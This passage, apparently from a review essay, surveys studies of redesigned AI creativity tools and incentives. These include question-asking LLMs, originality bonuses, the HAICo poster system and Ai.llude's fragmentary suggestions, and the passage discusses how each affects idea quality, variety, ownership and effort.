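In two of the experiments on lasting effects, people who chose to use AI for hints or tutoring did better afterwards than people who chose to use it for answers or drafts. If the way people use AI caused some of that difference, changing how they use it should reduce the harm. Researchers have tried to change it by redesigning the tools and, in one case, by paying people to use an ordinary tool differently.

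### Asking questions instead of supplying ideas

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, recruited 502 people in Britain for a preregistered experiment and analysed the results from 486. Everyone had to think of a new use for parts of a car, such as its cameras, lights or speakers. Some worked alone, and the others used GPT-4.1 in one of four ways.

One participant suggested using car cameras for video calls. The first exchange below is real, and the rest are illustrations based on the researchers' instructions.

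- An LLM that asked questions pointed out that the cameras can also see in low light and infrared. The participant then developed the idea into a security system that detects threats. In this group, the LLM also offered an analogy from another field and asked for another version. Participants chose the most original of their ideas and answered questions about the details, such as who would use it.
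- An LLM that made suggestions might propose three developed ideas, including a parked car that serves as a private booth for talking to a doctor. The participant would rewrite the original idea, using the suggestions or ignoring them, and then get three more on how to make it useful.
- An LLM that took the lead might turn "use car cameras for video calls" into a 40-word proposal for a kit that connects care homes with relatives. The participant could edit the proposal before submitting it.
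- An ordinary LLM had no special instructions. The participant might ask it for ten better ideas and paste in one of them.
- Without an LLM, the participant would improve the video-call idea alone.

Four people who had worked in a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score. They measured variety as the distance between each idea's embedding and the average embedding of the other ideas in its group. Participants rated how much the idea felt like their own and how much mental effort it took.

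| | Quality (1 to 7) | Variety | Ownership (1 to 7) | Effort (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM asks questions | 2.96 | 0.38 | 5.71 | 60 |
| LLM makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.33 | 5.24 | 58 |
| LLM takes the lead | 3.11 | 0.31 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Ordinary LLM | 2.70 | 0.38 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No LLM | 2.68 | 0.34 | 6.11 | 57 |

Only two kinds of help produced significantly better ideas than no help. Quality rose by 0.55 standard deviations when the LLM took the lead and by 0.36 when it asked questions. But people's ideas were more alike and felt less like their own when the LLM took the lead than when it asked questions, even though everyone in the LLM-led group had thought of an idea before seeing the LLM's. In Qin and colleagues' study, people who started with their own ideas kept some of them independent. Starting that way did little to keep ideas independent here, perhaps because people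 could enter only ten words.

The researchers also read 20 conversations from each group that used an LLM. When the LLM took the lead, 90 percent of people accepted its version without adding anything. When it made suggestions, most people added nothing or only details it had already supplied. When it asked questions, everyone in the sample added something substantial of their own. People who added more tended to have more varied ideas, but not significantly better ones.

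It isn't clear that the questions made the difference. People who got them also had to write further versions of their idea and choose among them, while people working alone did not. Telling people to write three ideas and pick the most original might have worked just as well without an LLM. Defenders of drafting would welcome that explanation, because it attributes the benefit to the extra attempts.

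Maier and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 640 people invented products costing under £40 for British students. An LLM that asked questions again raised the quality of ideas, this time by about as much as one that rewrote the idea in a single step (0.49 and 0.50 standard deviations). Ideas developed through questions were again more varied than those from the single rewrite, but about half a standard deviation less varied than those of people using an ordinary LLM. The researchers had tested only for an advantage over the ordinary LLM, so they reported finding none. Neither experiment shows that questions make ideas more varied than an ordinary LLM, which is what most people have. But questions improved the ideas, which the ordinary LLM did not, and left people with a stronger sense of ownership.

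In the first experiment, people working alone felt more ownership (6.11) than people who received questions (5.71). The researchers say that questions preserve ownership, but a fairer reading is that questions reduce it less than the other kinds of help do.

### Paying people to be original

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* tested different bonuses with the same AI tool. Some participants were told to imagine a competition with thousands of entries, where only the most original submissions could win a bonus. The others could all earn a bonus by meeting a standard of technical quality. As noted earlier, the originality bonus made AI-assisted camera pitches more varied but had no clear effect on short stories.

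People paid for originality still used AI but kept less of what it wrote. A median of 67 percent of the three-word sequences in their pitches had first appeared in the AI's output, compared with 87 percent for people paid for quality. They put barely any more effort into prompting, so most of the extra variety in their pitches probably came from their own edits. Story writers paid for originality spent up to 50 percent longer on their prompts, but their stories were not significantly more varied.

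The bonus for quality may have caused part of the difference between the pitches. It rewarded people for communicating information about the camera, which gave them a reason to repeat the specifications they had received. Without a group paid a flat fee, we can't tell how much the quality bonus reduced variety and how much the other bonus increased it.

An LLM judge, GPT-6-Luna, gave somewhat lower marks for technical quality to work written for the originality bonus. The difference in quality doesn't explain the variety, though, because among pitches with the same mark, those written for originality were still less alike.

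Most participants described the AI as a tool and themselves as the person in charge. One said, "I prompted the AI and used the text as a framework." People paid for originality more often said they had added their own voice or touches. But people who kept most of the AI's words also said they had adapted the text to their taste and felt it was theirs. A few refused the AI's help, including one who ignored it almost completely because using it "was too easy."

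The bonus had much more effect on what people did with an AI draft than on whether they asked for one. Among those with access to AI, 91 percent of the story writers and 83 percent of the pitch writers requested at least one complete draft. A teacher who gives marks for originality might therefore get more varied essays without getting students to write their own first drafts. The researchers suggest such marking as an alternative to restricting AI, but they tested the idea only on paid adults who each wrote a single piece.

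### Exploring before refining

*Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes HAICo, an image system that delays the first image to keep people from merely tweaking it. A user enters a task, such as making a poster that persuades students to spend less time on their phones. HAICo then fills a grid with cards, each presenting a possible idea with a title, a short description and a small picture. It instructs GPT-5 to connect the task with distant subjects such as mythology, historical events and internet culture. One card used the "interrupting cow" from a well-known joke to represent interrupting a phone habit.

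The user can ask for more cards, edit them or write her own. In the researchers' example, a card about a Japanese forest path leads the user to write one about a view in Yosemite. HAICo makes a full image only when she chooses a card.

To refine that image, she opens a separate tab and describes a change, such as showing the students in the background having more fun. HAICo turns the request into a few named settings with a menu for each. One setting is the cow's role, which could be a friendly mascot, a playful coach, a tour guide or another role the user types in. HAICo then makes a new version. She can go back to the grid at any time and start on another idea without losing the first.

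The researchers tested HAICo with 24 people, most from computing backgrounds. Each made posters on one theme with HAICo and on another with ChatGPT. On average, they tried 2.9 distinct ideas with HAICo and 2.0 with ChatGPT. Raters who didn't know which system had produced a poster scored the HAICo posters higher for novelty (3.22 out of 5, compared with 2.41). Each person's set of posters was also more varied with HAICo. The posters did not differ significantly in usefulness.

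This is good evidence that HAICo led people to more unusual posters, but weaker evidence that they developed ideas of their own, because many of the unusual ideas came from the cards. Two participants said they had less agency with HAICo because they were guiding and selecting its ideas, while two others felt more in control because the menus let them direct the details. The comparison also can't show that the posters were more unusual because the two activities were separated. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the participants' tasks again, the instruction to use distant subjects produced more varied ideas than a plain request for creative and diverse ones. Someone might get much of the benefit by typing that instruction into ChatGPT.

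People may also stop exploring because going back is too much work. A designer who redefines a problem partway through a project may have to redo all the work that followed from the old definition. *StoryEnsemble* (Suh, Lai and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that links descriptions of users, their problems, possible solutions and scenarios. When a designer changes one of these, she can have AI update the later or earlier stages to match. In a study with 10 people, the researchers found that the tool made iteration quick and let people move flexibly between stages. But the AI also works out what each change implies, and Schön's architect learned about his site by doing that himself.

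### Text that has to be rewritten

*Ai.llude* (Zhou and Sterman, 2024) took the opposite approach and gave writers suggestions that were deliberately unfit to use as written. Its text editor offered two kinds of suggestion from GPT-3.5 Turbo. One was a fluent continuation of the story. For the other, the editor prompted the model separately for a plot turn, a detail of the setting, a harmless background event and a whimsical continuation, each limited to about 15 words, and inserted all four in a row. After the opening of *Alice in Wonderland*, for example, a creature might arrive with a magical book, a squirrel might climb onto Alice's lap, and the riverbank might turn out to be covered in wildflowers. A writer who wanted any of this would have to choose a piece and work it into the story.

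The researchers tested this early idea with 27 creative writers, most of them students or recent graduates, who each wrote a story in about an hour. The writers had to work alone for the first 15 minutes or 150 words. On average, they kept 60 percent of the words in a fluent suggestion and 16 percent of those in a fragmentary one. They also made nearly twice as many edits to the fragments (795 insertions and deletions, compared with 444).

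Some of that difference comes from the design, because a writer who picked one of the four fragments and left it unchanged would keep only about a quarter of the words. The low figure therefore reflects selection as well as rewriting. The writers' comments are more informative. Several said the fragments helped them compare directions for the plot. One kept none of them but said they "did help me think about what I wanted."

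The fragments were supposed to encourage writers to add something new, but fluent text could prompt new ideas too. One writer had a nervous narrator on the way to a blind date. In the LLM's fluent suggestion, the narrator reaches a cosy diner. The writer interrupted that suggestion with a long new passage in which the narrator's pager goes off, with a message revealing that the narrator's lifelong nemesis, whom the narrator has never seen, is a woman with red hair. The LLM's suggestion had no pager message or nemesis.

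Nobody rated the stories, so the study can't show whether the fragments led to better ones. It's also unclear whether rewriting makes a story feel more like the writer's own, because the correlations between rewriting and ownership were weak. The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far behind current models, though a better model could supply more interesting fragments as easily as more fluent paragraphs.

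### What writers want to hand over

These designs rest on the assumption that people want to keep developing ideas themselves. For *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 writers about what they would let AI do, dividing the work into Flower and Hayes's writing processes. The answers depended on whether the writers thought their contribution lay mainly in the content, as academics often did, or in the form, as fiction writers often did.

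| Stage | Writers who care most about content | Writers who care most about form |
|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | Keep it, with little help from AI | Accept prompts to get started |
| Organising | Accept help, but keep control of the logic | Accept an outline that leaves their style alone |
| Setting goals | Set the goals, and let AI help with structure | Set the goals, and let AI help with structure |
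| Putting ideas into words | Hand over much of it | Keep it |
| Evaluating | Hand over checks of grammar and clarity | Accept limited help |
| Revising | Welcome help with making the text concise | Keep it, including deliberate breaches of the rules |

A novelist who also writes research papers felt most ownership over "how sentences are sculpted" in fiction, but was happy to delegate most of the writing of a paper because "the write-up itself is just a write-up and nothing more."

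Writers kept for themselves the work that felt like their own contribution, which may not be where their ideas develop. If McCloskey was right that authors find the flaws in an argument by writing it out, an academic who lets AI write the sentences may also lose some of the content she wants to protect. Novelists who insist on writing their own sentences are closer to Chiang's advice, whatever their reasons.

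Writers also delegated what they were bad at. A hobbyist who writes fantasy wanted to write the characters' conversations and thoughts but sought help with describing scenes, "something that as a writer, I'm not that great at." This help probably improves the story, but it gives the writer the least practice at the skill that most needs it. A tool that follows writers' preferences could therefore protect their sense of ownership while holding back their development.

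Reza and colleagues' 15 interviews show that such preferences exist, but not how common they are. The writers were also describing what they would like, and admitted that deadlines changed it. One usually asked ChatGPT to turn a list of points into a draft only when time was short.

### Will people accept the extra work?

People use AI to save effort, so they may turn off a feature that adds work or switch to a tool without it. There is some evidence for this. Zhou and Sterman dropped the first version of their fragments, which had no punctuation or capital letters, because people in a pilot test found it too hard to read. Writers thought the final version was lower quality than the fluent text and were less motivated to ask for it. One writer tried it once and then used only the fluent suggestions. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, the participants who kept the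 most AI text had more experience with AI than the others. Practice with AI therefore doesn't seem to teach people to rely on it less, although people who like relying on AI may also be the ones who use it most.

Other results suggest that people will accept effort if they benefit from it. In Maier and colleagues' first experiment, people whose LLM asked questions reported the most mental effort, but on average they also enjoyed using it more than the other groups did. Most of the people who tried HAICo preferred it to ChatGPT. It did some of the prompting for them, and they needed about half as many requests to refine each idea (1.6 versus 2.9). A tool can evidently make people consider more ideas without making every step harder.

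But Maier and colleagues paid their participants and didn't let them switch to another kind of help, so the experiment can't show what those people would choose at home. HAICo's users tried it for about an hour or less, and five of them said ChatGPT was still useful when they already knew what they wanted. Skipping the exploring stage is sensible in that case, but people can become sure of an idea too early.

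The writers Reza and colleagues interviewed wanted a switch for a different reason. They wanted to turn AI off so that it wouldn't keep interrupting them and they could concentrate on drafting. They also wanted to be able to reject its suggestions without having it change their text directly. A tool that starts switched off might therefore help some writers more than one that makes them rewrite its output.

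### After the tool is gone

Questions, HAICo and the originality bonus each improved some aspect of the work people did with AI, and the fragments in Ai.llude at least changed how people revised. But none of these studies then had participants do a new task without AI.

HAICo's users did report learning more than they had with ChatGPT (5.29 out of 7, compared with 3.12). With ChatGPT, they mostly mentioned learning how the program behaved or how to prompt it, whereas with HAICo they more often mentioned facts related to their poster's theme, or new ideas. After using HAICo, a few people began their ChatGPT session by asking for ideas instead of an image, and eight said they planned to work this way in future. They had apparently learned a better way to use AI, but it still involved asking ChatGPT for ideas rather than thinking of them alone.

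Guidance may even do harm, as it seemed to in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. But their participants read a fixed list, whereas Maier and colleagues' LLM responded to each person's idea and waited for another idea. Having to answer might give people practice in developing their own ideas, or they might come to depend on the LLM's questions, as they can on answers.

The evidence for co-creation is no better on this point, because McGuire and colleagues didn't ask the people in their poetry experiment to write another poem alone. A proper test would assign people to use an LLM that asks questions, an ordinary LLM or no LLM for several weeks, and then have everyone develop a new story through several drafts without help.
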